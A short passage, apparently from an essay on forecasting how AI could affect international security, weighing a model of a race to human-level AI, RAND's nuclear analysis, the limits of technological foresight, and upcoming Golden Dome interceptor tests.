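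Some scenarios assume a decisive outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the first country to build human-level AI gains decisive dominance and the loser gets almost nothing. The model shows how believing in this outcome could make countries reckless, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

RAND's failure to find a way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction is much stronger evidence than a failure to imagine an entirely new weapon would be, because the team could check its conclusion against the number of warheads and the area of farmland. Pimpale is more confident about foresight and expects the first decisive technology to be one that people have already thought of. The novelist H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built one, but one successful prediction chosen in hindsight doesn't show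 how many inventions nobody foresaw.

None of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. Some inputs to the scenarios will become easier to measure, however. For example, Golden Dome's flight tests in 2027 should provide better evidence of whether contractors can launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and what it costs them.
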